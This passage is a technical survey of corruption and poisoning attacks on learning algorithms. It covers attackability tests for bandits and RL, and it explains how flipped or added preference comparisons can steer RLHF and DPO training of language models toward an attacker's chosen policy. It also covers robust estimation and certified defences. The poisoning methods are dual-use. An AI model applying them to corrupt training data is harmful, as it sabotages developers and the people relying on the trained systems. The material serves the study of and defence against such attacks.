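Uneven data makes the problem worse. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) uses a similar tree and data collected by choosing actions at random. With three branches at every junction, any given state at the fifth level appears in about one episode in 81, so an attacker can hide what happens there with few changes.

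Ye and colleagues express this through a coverage coefficient, which is small when the log has little data on some part of the process. For a log of n episodes, corruption adds at most order CH/(n × coverage) to the loss of their offline algorithm, and their lower bound is the same without the factor H. If coverage is about 1/60, as expected when 60 pairs appear equally often, 100 units of corruption in 60,000 episodes give a lower bound of about 0.1 per episode, in a model where an episode's total reward is at most 1.

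Q-learning is a common method that updates its value estimates after every step and can learn from data that another policy collects. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies an attacker who has a fixed probability of replacing each reward and can choose any number as the replacement. A single huge false reward can ruin an ordinary average, so standard Q-learning is vulnerable even if the attacker changes only a few rewards.

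## Which problems are cheap to attack

A lower bound can be proved using any problem on which learners do badly. For example, the proof that a budget of 2R can ruin any learner with clean regret R uses two arms with unrelated rewards. It doesn't show whether a particular news site or delivery network is just as vulnerable. Since 2021, researchers have developed tests to determine this for a given problem and target. Some problems resist small-budget attacks even when the learner uses an ordinary algorithm with no defences.

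A budget is small if it grows more slowly than T. A target is attackable if, for any no-regret learner, a strong adversary with a small budget can make the learner play the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

### A target that can never look best

In *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) found the first resistant problems in linear bandits, where every arm's mean reward depends on the same unknown vector θ. Suppose a news site has an article about sport with features (1, 0), one about politics with features (0, 1), and one that covers both with features (0.5, 0.5). If θ is (0.3, 0.1), their click rates are 30%, 10% and 20%. An attacker wants the site to show the mixed article.

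The oracle attack would leave the mixed article's click rate at 20% and push the other two below 20%. But for any θ, the mixed article's click rate is the average of the other two, so they can't both be below 20%.

Ignoring the linear formula and erasing every click on the other two articles doesn't help the attacker against LinUCB, which ranks articles by predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The mixed article's predicted reward is the average of the other two predictions, and its bonus is smaller than the average of their bonuses. One of the other articles therefore always ranks higher, so LinUCB never shows the mixed article, whatever the attacker does.

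This protects the site against only one target. The attacker can still promote the politics article by reducing the sport article's click rate to 0% and the mixed article's to 5%. These rates fit θ = (0, 0.1), under which the politics article is the best of the three. The site loses 20 clicks per hundred page views, twice what it would have lost by showing the mixed article.

### The test for linear bandits

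In the two-worlds argument, the attacker needs a second world in which the target has the same reward as before but is the best arm. The test checks whether any θ describes such a world. It divides θ into a part along the target's feature vector, which determines the target's reward, and a perpendicular part, which does not affect it. The test keeps the first part fixed and finds the second part that puts the target above every other arm by the largest possible margin, ε*. A limit on the length of θ keeps the rewards on their usual scale. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. Wang, Xu and Wang prove that the target is attackable exactly when ε* is positive.

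One of the paper's examples has a target with features (0, 1) and two other arms with features (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true θ is (1, 1), so the rewards are 1, 3 and 1 (rescaling would satisfy the limit on length). If the target's reward stays at 1, the other two rewards always average 2, so ε* is −1. Without the third arm, the attacker could use θ = (−2, 1), which lowers the second arm's reward to 0. An arm that is neither the best nor the target can therefore make the target safe from attack.

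Whether the target is attackable also depends on its true reward. If that reward were −1 instead of 1, the attacker could lower the rewards of both other arms to −2, and the target would be attackable.

When arms are unrelated, their feature vectors are perpendicular, so the attacker can lower each arm's reward separately. Wang, Xu and Wang conclude that ordinary bandits are always attackable. This requires some room to push the other arms' rewards below the target's.

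The proof that LinUCB resists attack when ε* is negative assumes that an attack succeeds and derives a contradiction. If the attack succeeds, LinUCB plays the target in nearly every round. The attacker's budget is too small to shift the average of so many rewards, so the learner's estimate of the target's reward is almost correct. In a late round when LinUCB plays the target, the target ranks first even though its bonus is close to zero and the less familiar arms have larger bonuses. The learner's estimate of θ must therefore rank the target first even without the bonuses, while leaving its reward unchanged. A negative ε* rules out such a θ.

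Wang, Xu and Wang also count ε* = 0 as unattackable, which is right for the mixed article but not in general. In their three-arm example, suppose the target's true reward is 0, so the other two average 0 and ε* = 0. The attacker can lower the target to −0.03 and the other two to −0.06, which makes the target best by 0.03. If this reduction shrinks like T^(−1/4) as the horizon T grows, LinUCB plays the other arms only about T^(3/4) times, and the attacker's total change to the rewards is of the same order. Their proof assumes that changes to the target's average reward become negligible compared with the bonuses, but in this attack they don't.

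### Attacking without knowing θ

An attacker who doesn't know θ needs to learn only the target's reward, because the test uses no other part of θ. Wang, Xu and Wang propose an attack in two stages. In the first, the attacker feeds the learner rewards from an invented θ that makes the target look best. The learner plays the target, and the attacker observes the target's true rewards. The attacker then runs the test with an estimate of the target's reward and, if ε* is positive, switches to the rewards the test found.

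Against LinUCB, the best first stage lasts about √T rounds, and the attack's total corruption is of order T^(3/4). Against robust phased elimination, the total is of order T^(4/5). Over a million rounds, these totals are about 32,000 and 63,000, ignoring constants. The second total does not contradict robust phased elimination's guarantee, which covers only corruption budgets C below about √T when the learner does not know C.

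At the start of the second stage of the attack on LinUCB, the attacker corrects all the invented target rewards with a single conspicuous change. If the first stage had 1,000 plays of the target and each invented reward was 0.5 too high, the change is about −500, which is impossible if rewards must stay between 0 and 1.

In simulations with 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds, the attack made both algorithms play the target arm in most rounds. The researchers redrew each problem until it was attackable, so the simulations did not test whether the attack fails on other problems.

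### Several steps in a row

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) extends the test to linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and transition probabilities at each step are linear in known features. The target is now a policy. The test looks for reward parameters at every step that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

1. In every state that the target policy visits, its action is worth at least ε more than any other action, counting all later rewards.
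2. The target policy's actions in those states keep their true rewards, so the attacker pays nothing while the learner follows the policy.
3. The reward parameters stay within a fixed length, which limits the size of each change.

The target policy is attackable if and only if the largest margin, ε*, is positive.

Later rewards can protect a problem from attack even when every state and action has its own reward. Suppose a van makes two choices on each trip and rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The target policy starts with road A, which gives 0.1 and leads to junction X or junction Y with equal probability. The policy then earns 1 at X or 0.2 at Y, so it is worth 0.7. Road B always leads to X. The attacker can reduce the reward for taking road B to 0, but the van still earns 1 at X. To remove that reward, the attacker would have to corrupt feedback on half of all trips, because the target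 policy collects it that often. Road B is therefore worth at least 1, and ε* is −0.3.

If road B led to a junction that the target policy never visits, the attacker could erase the rewards there too, which would make the target policy's actions best by at least 0.2 everywhere. Rangi and colleagues constructed another resistant two-step problem in separate work in 2022, and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives ε* = −0.1 for it.

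### The proof and its limits

If ε* is positive, an oracle attack using the rewards from the test's solution succeeds, because each departure from the target policy adds at least ε* to the learner's regret. With regret of 10,000 over a million episodes and ε* = 0.2, the learner departs in at most 50,000 episodes. With ε* = 0.001, the limit would be ten million, which exceeds the number of episodes, so the attack has a guarantee only over much longer horizons.

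The proof of the other direction uses one learner, LSVI-UCB, which estimates the value of each action by regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. If an attack succeeded, the learner would visit every state on the target policy's path so often that a small budget could not distort the rewards there. Its estimates would be nearly correct at the last step, then at each earlier step back to the start. Since these estimates still favor the target policy, they yield reward parameters that satisfy all three conditions with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts a negative ε*.

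The paper calls this learner standard, but the proof modifies it. To satisfy the third condition, the modified learner regularises the regression increasingly strongly, pulling the estimates towards zero. Its regret bound rises from order √T to order T^(3/4), or from 1,000 to about 32,000 over a million episodes, ignoring constants. It remains unproved whether the usual version resists attacks equally well. For ε* = 0, the proof covers only attackers that leave the target policy's rewards unchanged, so it does not cover the small reduction that defeats LinUCB.

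The definition of success is also strict, since the attacker must make one chosen policy best in every state that policy visits. An attacker who only wants the van to perform badly could try many other targets. The paper includes a version of the test in which the attacker accepts any of several actions in each state, provided that all the resulting policies visit the same states.

### Experiments with learned features

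Most realistic tasks are not linear in any obvious features, so the researchers used a neural network to learn features that make four benchmark tasks approximately linear. Because this learning is random, the same task can have a positive ε* in one run and a negative one in another. For each task, they collected 100 versions with a positive ε* and 100 with a negative one, and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes, using rewards computed by the test.

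| Task | Behaviour the attacker wants | Attack succeeded when ε* > 0 | Attack failed when ε* ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | never reach the goal | 98% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | head for the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | hold still at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

The researchers also found that the attacker's total changes grew more slowly over time in every version with a positive ε*. Depending on the task, this slowdown was absent in 92% to 100% of the other versions.

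These results are good evidence that a positive ε* predicts a successful attack. The failed attacks are weaker evidence of resistance, because their rewards came from a test that had already found no way to make the target best, and another attack might have done better. The experiments also show that resistance depends on the learner's features as well as the task. Since learned features become more alike as training converges, it is unclear whether attacks on a fully trained system would usually succeed.

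In a separate test on small artificial problems, random errors in the reward parameters rarely changed the sign of ε* when it was more than 0.1 from zero. When ε* was closer to zero, the sign stayed the same in only 60% of cases at the highest noise level. Even small errors in the features often changed the sign, which is a concern when the features are learned.

### Routes, networks and lists

In a combinatorial bandit, the learner chooses a set of basic items, such as the roads in a route, and observes each item's outcome. Because there can be exponentially many sets, an attack that treats each set as a separate arm may need a budget larger than T, even if that budget grows only like log T.

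Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, require an attack to work within a horizon T that grows only polynomially with the number of items. They measure attack cost by the number of outcomes the attacker changes, regardless of the size of each change. Their test sets the reward of every item outside the target set to zero, then compares the target set's reward with that of the best other set. If the target set's reward is higher, the set is attackable, and the attack cost against a combinatorial version of UCB is of order log T. If it is lower, some no-regret learner resists the attack. They leave out ties because the outcome depends on how the learner breaks them.

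When the learner minimises costs between 0 and 1, the attacker raises the cost of every item outside the target to 1. Suppose the target route ends with three roads that cost 0.8 each, and a driver could take two other roads instead. Because the alternative has only two roads, the attacker can raise its total cost to at most 2, which is still below the 2.4 for the target's three roads. The attacker therefore cannot make the learner prefer the target route.

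A spanning tree, which connects every point in a network without loops, has no such protection. All spanning trees of a network have the same number of links, so any other tree replaces at least one of the target's links with one that now costs 1, and cannot cost less than the target. The same is true when a site recommends a list of items and the user clicks the first attractive one, because replacing an item in the target list with one that nobody clicks can only reduce the chance of a click.

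Balasubramanian and colleagues checked these predictions on a 1,892-node network from Flickr data. For routes they had built to fail the test, the attack cost grew linearly with T and the learner almost never chose the target. For spanning trees and randomly chosen routes, the cost grew more slowly than T and the attack succeeded.

The same paper also describes a problem that can be attacked only if the attacker knows the mean rewards. It contains many pairs of items, and the attacker may promote any pair but can succeed only with the one that is slightly better than the rest. An attacker who doesn't know which pair that is has to make the learner try them in turn. To promote one pair, the attacker must make an item in each of the others look bad, then raise that item's average again before the learner will try its pair. Each correction takes longer than the last because the average already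 includes more observations. If the small difference in means is 0.1, the number of rounds needed grows roughly tenfold with each new pair. In ordinary and linear bandits, an attacker who doesn't know the means has to corrupt more feedback but can still succeed.

### A cap on each change

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies Q-learning when an attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, with no limit on the total change. The learner discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so changing every reward by Δ shifts an action's long-run value by at most Δ/(1 − γ), or 10Δ when γ = 0.9.

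Suppose the target policy differs from the best policy in one state, where its action is worth 1 less. To make the target action look better, the attacker has to lower the best action's value and raise the target action's value by more than 1 in total. This is impossible if Δ is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 when γ = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues construct an attack that succeeds whenever Δ is above (1 + γ)/2, or 0.95. Between 0.05 and 0.95, their theorems do not settle whether an attack can work.

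An attack that succeeds under this cap may still fail the earlier tests, because it can keep changing rewards after the learner has adopted the target policy, so that the total change grows in proportion to T. An attack that does not adapt to what the learner has learned can also take a number of steps exponential in the number of states, since Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration may take that long to visit them all. An attacker who adapts to the learner's current estimates can succeed in polynomial time when the target policy specifies actions in only a few states, but this requires a larger Δ.

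Both thresholds are proportional to the difference in value between the best action and the target action. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest designing rewards so that the best action is worth much more than any other. If the difference in the example were 2 instead of 1, the attacker would need to change rewards by at least 0.1 to have any chance of success.

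## Learning from corrupted human preferences

People struggle to score an essay's quality, but they can usually tell which of two essays is better. Developers therefore train many language models on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. An attacker can flip these labels or add false comparisons to the data.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model that predicts which answers people choose. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making chosen answers more likely and rejected answers less likely than they were under the reference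 model.

When the attacker flips labels, the budget C is the number of flips. Each flip changes a label by 1, so the sum of the changes equals the number of corrupted rounds.

### How much a comparison reveals

The Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of preferences, assigns every answer a hidden reward. If one answer's reward leads another's by x, annotators choose the first answer with probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An answer with a lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons, a lead of 5 wins 99.3%, and a lead of 6 wins 99.8%. A few dozen labels are enough to distinguish a lead of 0 from a lead of 1, but distinguishing 5 from 6 takes a few thousand.

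The constant κ is the smallest slope of σ over all the leads that can occur, so it measures how informative the least informative comparison is. The slope is 0.25 when two answers are equally good and shrinks exponentially as the lead grows. κ is about 0.1 if leads can reach 2 and about 0.0025 if they can reach 6. (In the earlier discussion of click rates that follow a curve, κ was 1 divided by the smallest slope, so a small κ here corresponds to a large one there.)

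### Duelling bandits with flipped labels

In a duelling bandit, the learner shows two arms in each round and sees only which one wins. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a strong adversary that sees the pair and the true label before deciding whether to flip the label. Rewards are linear in d known features. Regret adds up how far both arms fall short of the best arm, so showing the best arm beside a poor one still adds regret.

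Earlier work assumed a weaker adversary that corrupts the results of all possible duels before the learner picks a pair. Di and colleagues report that, against this adversary, the regret bound of an algorithm by Saha and Gaillard for K unrelated arms has a corruption term of only C.

Against the strong adversary, their own algorithm, RCDB, gives less weight to labels from unfamiliar kinds of pairs, as CW-OFUL does with rewards. It picks the pair with the highest total predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between the two arms. If the learner knows C, the regret is of order

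(d√T + dC)/κ,

ignoring logarithms, and a lower bound of the same order applies to every algorithm.

The proof of the dC part adapts the earlier argument about hiding one arm among ten. Here the attacker randomizes the results of the good arm's first C duels.

A small κ makes each flip more damaging because the attacker needs fewer flips to hide a given lead. Suppose the good arm leads by 1. If the slope is 0.25, the arm wins 75% of its duels, and the attacker has to flip one label in four to make it look average. With 100 flips, the attacker can hide the arm for 400 duels. If the slope is 0.01, the arm wins 51% of its duels, so the attacker has to flip only one label in a hundred, and 100 flips can hide it for 10,000 duels. Di and colleagues prove the 1/κ factor differently. They multiply all rewards by 1/κ and flatten the curve to match, so the learner sees the same labels but loses 1/κ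 times as much from each mistake.

The lower bound uses a preference curve with the same slope at every reward gap that occurs. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest when two arms have similar rewards, and a learner that has found good arms mostly compares them with each other. A second algorithm, RCDB-S, estimates the slope for each duel, which removes the 1/κ factor from the √T term. The factor remains in the corruption term because a strong adversary can concentrate its flips on lopsided duels, where the curve is flatter. The lower bound does not show whether another algorithm could remove the factor from that term too.

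With ten features, C = 100, a million rounds and leads of up to 2, the guarantee improves from about 105,000 to about 30,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With leads of up to 6, it becomes useless because one term that does not grow with T is about 149 million, while regret cannot exceed 12 million.

### When the worst episodes matter most

A policy with a good average return can still do very badly in rare episodes, so some learners aim to improve the worst outcomes instead. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, by Ni and Lai, scores a policy by its conditional value-at-risk, the average return over the worst share α of its episodes. With α = 0.2, only the worst fifth count. After each episode, an annotator compares its trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory, and a strong adversary may flip the label.

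For T episodes and a known C, the regret is of order

(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. The factor d is the number of reward features the learner has to estimate, and 1/κ reflects how little some comparisons reveal. The two terms depend on α differently because random errors and deliberate ones add up differently.

Conditional value-at-risk in effect weights each episode. The weights average 1, but a bad episode can weigh up to 1/α, so the squared weights average at most 1/α. Random errors accumulate like the square root of a sum of squares, so the first term grows by a factor of √(1/α). An attacker can concentrate its flips on comparisons that affect the worst episodes, where an error may count 1/α times, so the second term grows by a factor of 1/α. With ten features, κ = 0.1, C = 100 and a million episodes, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 raises the first term from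 100,000 to about 224,000 and the second from 10,000 to 50,000.

The fixed reference can make a small κ hard to avoid. If the reference is very poor, nearly every trajectory beats it, and the learner cannot choose a closer comparison. An attacker can then make a trajectory with a lead of 6 look like one with a lead of 5 by flipping only about one label in 240.

If the learner must also estimate the transitions from uncorrupted observations, the bound gains a term of order (H/α)(SA + S√(AT)). For the delivery van with α = 0.2, this term is about 870,000 over a million trips. The 1/α factor appears because misjudging the chance of a disaster by one percentage point can shift the disaster's weight in the average over the worst fifth of outcomes by five percentage points.

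Ni and Lai tested the method on a two-step problem with 6,000 episodes, 20 flipped labels and α = 0.2. Its mean regret over ten trials ranged from 2,603 to 2,700 across four attacks. A version that allowed for corruption but weighted all labels equally had mean regret between 5,367 and 5,505. Ignoring corruption could give even lower regret on this problem, but it made the learner's confidence set unreliable. With 80 flips, the set failed to contain the true reward parameters throughout the run in all ten trials.

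### Fixed sets of comparisons

Developers often train on comparisons they have already collected. In this setting, the attacker controls a fraction ε of the records, as with the fixed logs of episodes.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies n agents, each with its own reward. Every record contains two trajectories and one label per agent, and the attacker can rewrite everything in the records it controls. The learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The learner's loss is the sum of what each agent could still gain by making such a change.

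Under uniform coverage, the loss from corruption grows almost linearly with ε. Uniform coverage requires the compared trajectories to differ in every direction of the feature space, so that the labels reveal every part of the rewards. The trajectories must also cover every direction at each step to reveal the transitions. This condition is demanding, and an attacker can easily hide a direction that appears in few records, as with rarely visited states.

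A weaker assumption, unilateral coverage, requires good data only about one equilibrium and what happens when a single agent departs from it. The error bound then grows with √ε instead of roughly ε. For ε = 1%, this raises the corruption factor from about 0.01 to 0.1, before multiplying by the number of agents and other constants.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), by Mandal and colleagues, had already studied the single-agent case. According to Nika and colleagues, one of its methods had an error of order ε^(1/4), which is about 0.32 when ε = 1%, and another reduced the order to √ε. The multi-agent algorithms for Nash equilibria take too long to run in practice. A faster algorithm also has an error of order √ε, but it finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator recommends actions and no agent gains by deciding in advance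 to ignore the recommendations.

### How many false comparisons an attack needs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many false comparisons an attacker must add to a clean data set to make training produce a policy of the attacker's choice. They assume the attacker knows the data and the training method, and can write answers with whatever features it needs.

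Each false comparison has limited influence, because a label stops affecting the model once the model strongly agrees with it. For RLHF without a penalty for leaving the reference model, dividing the clean data's total pull away from the attacker's target by about 0.28 gives a number of false comparisons that is enough to steer the model to that target. If 100,000 clean comparisons pull away by an average of 0.01 each, about 3,600 false ones are enough.

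In the worst case, the upper bound on the number of comparisons an attacker needs to add grows in proportion to the clean data set. The bound shows that this many comparisons are enough, but later work cites it as proof that attackers need that many. The paper's lower bound for DPO is a term that grows with the square of the distance between the target and the reference model, minus the number of clean comparisons. With a distance of 10 and a standard regularisation strength of 1, the lower bound is about 360 comparisons when there are no clean data. It falls to zero once the data set contains 360 clean comparisons, so it provides little reassurance about large data sets.

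An attacker who can edit stored labels can corrupt the data without adding to it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies label flips against DPO when the model's log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from normalisation. If the clean data pull the model away from the attacker's target with strength g, the attacker needs at least g/(2β) flips, where β is a DPO setting that scales the effect of each comparison.

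The attacker needs more flips if the comparisons concern different things. Suppose each flip can shift the pull by at most 1. Ten flips in the same direction can then shift it by 10. If the effects of any two flips have a cosine of at most 0.1, ten flips can shift it by only about 4.4, so no ten-flip attack can reach a target if the pull against it exceeds 4.4. A developer could use this test to rule out small attacks on a particular target.

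In an experiment with 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data, flipping seven preferences moved the trained policy by about 0.224, measured by the absolute changes in its probabilities. The researchers built the target so that exactly seven flips would reach it. The result shows the attack can find an effective set of flips, but not how many an attacker would need to reach a harmful target it chose itself.

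### Removing the most influential comparisons

A developer can estimate how much damage a flipped label would do without knowing which labels are false. In the same kind of DPO model, the potential damage depends on the size of the difference between the two answers' features, which stays the same when the winner and loser are swapped. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use this to rank all the comparisons by potential damage before training. Given an upper bound C on the number of flips, one method removes the C highest-ranked comparisons, and a softer version keeps them with reduced weight.

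Both methods were tested on 160,000 comparisons, of which 48,000 (30%) had flipped labels. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ordinary DPO policy and the policy trained on clean data was 0.155. Removal reduced this to 0.018, and the softer method to 0.064. This is the most favourable case for removal, since the attacker corrupts the comparisons that removal is designed to discard.

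An attack aimed at a particular policy was much harder to stop. DPO with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model had a divergence of 0.130, which fell to 0.118 with removal and 0.123 with the softer method. Across three data sets, both methods with the penalty did better than ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack, because discarding good comparisons and adding the penalty also distort the result.

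### Neural networks and honest disagreement

The main guarantees for preference data assume known features, while a language model learns its features during training. The effect of flipping a preference label therefore changes during training, so a developer cannot reliably rank the comparisons by this effect once in advance. Yang, Xu and Lai ran only preliminary tests on small nonlinear policies, and their main experiments used fixed text features instead of training a full language model.

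The defences also need an upper bound on the number of false labels. A developer could estimate one by asking trusted annotators to relabel a random sample, but this would count honest disagreements as false labels.

Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones. The Bradley–Terry model fits a single reward gap of about 0.85 in favor of short answers, which describes neither group. The same labels could come from annotators who all prefer short answers and an attacker who flips 30% of their labels at random. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases from the labels alone. A method that discards the worst-fitting labels would remove the minority's labels in the first case and the attacker's in the second.

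Knowing who gave each label would help. The multi-agent model allows for some disagreement, since each agent has its own reward and its own label in every record. To apply it to annotators, a developer would have to know which annotators share preferences. Even then, an attacker could pose as a group with unusual tastes.

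## Training sets with a poisoned part

Most machine learning systems learn from a training set that a developer collects, not from data they choose. The learner fits this set once, so an attacker has to interfere before training starts. As with fixed logs and preference data, the attacker's budget is a contamination fraction ε or a number of examples. The attacker can usually rewrite those examples completely, so the size of each change does not count toward the budget.

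### Malicious noise

Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) studies learners whose examples sometimes come from an attacker. Each example is honest with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise the attacker chooses both the input and its label. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* asks how large ε can be if the learner must still reach a target error r on honest inputs. Its argument uses two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. Diochnos's *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a simpler version with only two inputs.

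Suppose a spam filter receives two kinds of email. Newsletters make up 90% of the mail and are always legitimate. Invoices make up the other 10% and are either all legitimate or all spam. The attacker controls 100 of the 1,100 training examples and makes each one an invoice with the wrong label. The 1,000 honest examples include about 100 correctly labeled invoices. In either case, the training set contains about 100 invoices marked legitimate and about 100 marked spam. Any fixed rule for invoices therefore gets 10% of the mail wrong in one of the two cases.

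The false labels balance the honest ones when ε = (1 − ε)r, so the learner can tolerate only noise rates below r/(1 + r), which is 9.1% here. An attacker with a higher rate can keep this balance by using the excess to pass on honest examples. Equivalently, no fixed rule can guarantee an error below ε/(1 − ε), however much data the learner collects. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) notes that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements on the training set essentially achieves this error.

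A filter that flips a coin for each invoice gets only 5% of the mail wrong in either case. Blanc proves that randomised predictions can halve the error in general, which is the best possible, using a reasonable number of examples. A fixed rule can do about as well unless single inputs make up a large share of the data, as invoices do here.

In this model, the attacker can replace only a randomly selected set of examples. An attacker who chooses which examples to replace can also remove evidence for the correct label. If 200 of 1,000 examples are invoices, flipping the labels of 100 leaves the invoices' labels evenly split, so controlling 10% of the data is enough to force a fixed rule to an error of 20%. Blanc shows that the best possible error against this attacker is 2ε for fixed rules and 1.5ε for randomised ones. It falls to ε if the learner knows the true frequency of each kind of input.

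Random labeling mistakes do far less harm. If each label is wrong with probability η, a rule with true error R disagrees with a share η + R(1 − 2η) of the labels, so the best rule still has the fewest disagreements for any η below one half. At 40% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 42%. Telling them apart takes about 25 times as many examples as it would without noise, according to the bound Diochnos presents. He also shows that the same method needs no more data when an adversary decides whether to flip each label, as long as the examples are drawn at random. Most of the harm from malicious noise therefore comes from the attacker's ability to pile false examples onto one rare input.

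The attacker's power grows when the learner sees only one kind of label. Suppose exactly one of eleven rare kinds of email is spam, and the filter trains only on legitimate mail. Each of the ten legitimate kinds makes up 1% of that mail. If the attacker adds the spam kind at the same rate, the filter can't tell which of the eleven is spam. Kearns and Li prove that with t such kinds, the tolerable noise rate is below r/(t − 1), which is 1% here instead of 9.1%.

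### Estimating a mean when 1% of the data is false

The same question arises when the data has no labels, for example when a learner estimates an average. In Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, each record comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from a distribution the attacker chooses.

Suppose the honest records follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, and the poisoned fraction ε is 1%. The bell curves for means of 0 and 0.025 overlap in all but about 1% of their area. Whichever mean is correct, the attacker can add records from the part of the other curve that doesn't overlap, so the data look the same in both cases. Any estimate is then wrong by at least about 0.013 in one of the two cases. For small ε, the unavoidable error is about 1.25ε, even with unlimited data.

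The error of the ordinary mean has no limit, because an attacker who corrupts one record in a billion can move the mean by any amount. The median is much safer. If the attacker makes 1% of the records enormous, the median moves by only about 0.013, which matches the lower bound.

Small errors add up across many dimensions. With d = 400 measurements per record, an attacker who shifts the median of every measurement by 0.013 moves the estimate √400 × 0.013, or about 0.25, from the true mean. Discarding distant records doesn't solve this. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) describes a simple method that drops every record further than 2√d = 40 from the origin and averages the rest. If the true mean is near the origin, honest records typically lie about √d = 20 from it, but false records at a distance just under 40 are also kept and can shift the average by 0.4.

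Statisticians already knew of estimators whose error does not grow with dimension, such as the Tukey median, but they had no efficient way to compute them. According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), two groups found the first efficient alternatives in 2016. One group, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, used a filter in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). When the honest data have variance 1 in every direction, the filter works as follows.

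1. Compute the mean and covariance of the records.
2. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is at most of order ε log(1/ε), return the mean.
4. Otherwise, remove records that lie too far out along that direction, and start again.

The filter works because false records cannot move the mean far without increasing the variance. To shift the mean by s, they must lie an average of s/ε away in that direction, which adds about ε × (s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. In the example, a shift of 0.2 requires false records about 20 away. That distance from the centre is ordinary for a record, but the variance in the direction of the shift rises from 1 to about 5. Honest records rarely lie more than 4 from the centre along a direction chosen in advance, so the false ones are easy to remove.

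An attack that passes the test in step 3 can add only about ε log(1/ε) to the variance, so it can shift the mean by at most about ε√log(1/ε). For ε = 1%, this bound is 0.021 in any dimension.

| Estimator | Error an attacker can cause with ε = 1% and 400 dimensions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | unlimited |
| Mean after dropping distant records | 0.4 |
| Median of each measurement | 0.25 |
| Filter, ignoring constants | 0.021 |
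| Lower bound for any estimator | 0.013 |

Ordinary sampling error adds about √(d/n) for n records in d dimensions, or about 0.02 for a million records. The original filter needed far too much data to be practical. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) proved that far fewer records are enough and reported experiments with the method in hundreds of dimensions.

### When ε = C/T is a fair comparison

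If an attacker corrupts a fraction ε of T rounds and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the corruption budget C is at most εT. For a million rounds and ε = 1%, C is at most 10,000. Against a weak adversary, the best bandit algorithms lose order C in total, or order ε per round, much like the error in estimating a mean.

A strong adversary can force a loss of order KC with K unrelated arms, or dC with d features, so the loss per round rises to Kε or dε. With ten arms and ε = 1%, the loss per round is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. The extra factor arises because the data are divided among the quantities the learner has to estimate. If a log contains equal numbers of records for ten arms, an attacker who can corrupt 1% of all the records can corrupt 10% of one arm's records. Robust mean estimation avoids this factor because each honest record carries information about all d coordinates, while a reward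 in a linear bandit provides only one number.

A learner that chooses its own data makes the imbalance worse, because it rarely plays arms that look poor. If it plays such an arm in only 1,000 of a million rounds, an attacker who controls 0.1% of the rounds can control all the feedback it gets on that arm.

This also explains why an unknown budget matters less for a fixed data set. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* gives an estimator that achieves the rate √(d/n) + ε√log(1/ε) without taking ε as an input, provided ε is below about 28%. No bandit learner has such a guarantee against a strong adversary, because the adversary can make the learner stop collecting honest rewards, whereas the honest records in a training set remain available whatever the learner does.

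### Splitting the data and voting

The filter's guarantee depends on assumptions about honest data that images and text do not satisfy. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead gives a certificate, a proof that a particular prediction would not change under any attack up to a stated size.

Their method uses a fixed hash function to sort the training examples into k separate parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote. Adding or removing one example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote and narrows the winner's lead by at most two. If 700 of 1,000 models classify an image as a cat and 300 classify it as a dog, the lead is 400, and adding 199 examples cannot change the result. Rewriting an example counts as one removal and one addition. The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker picks the examples or what they contain.

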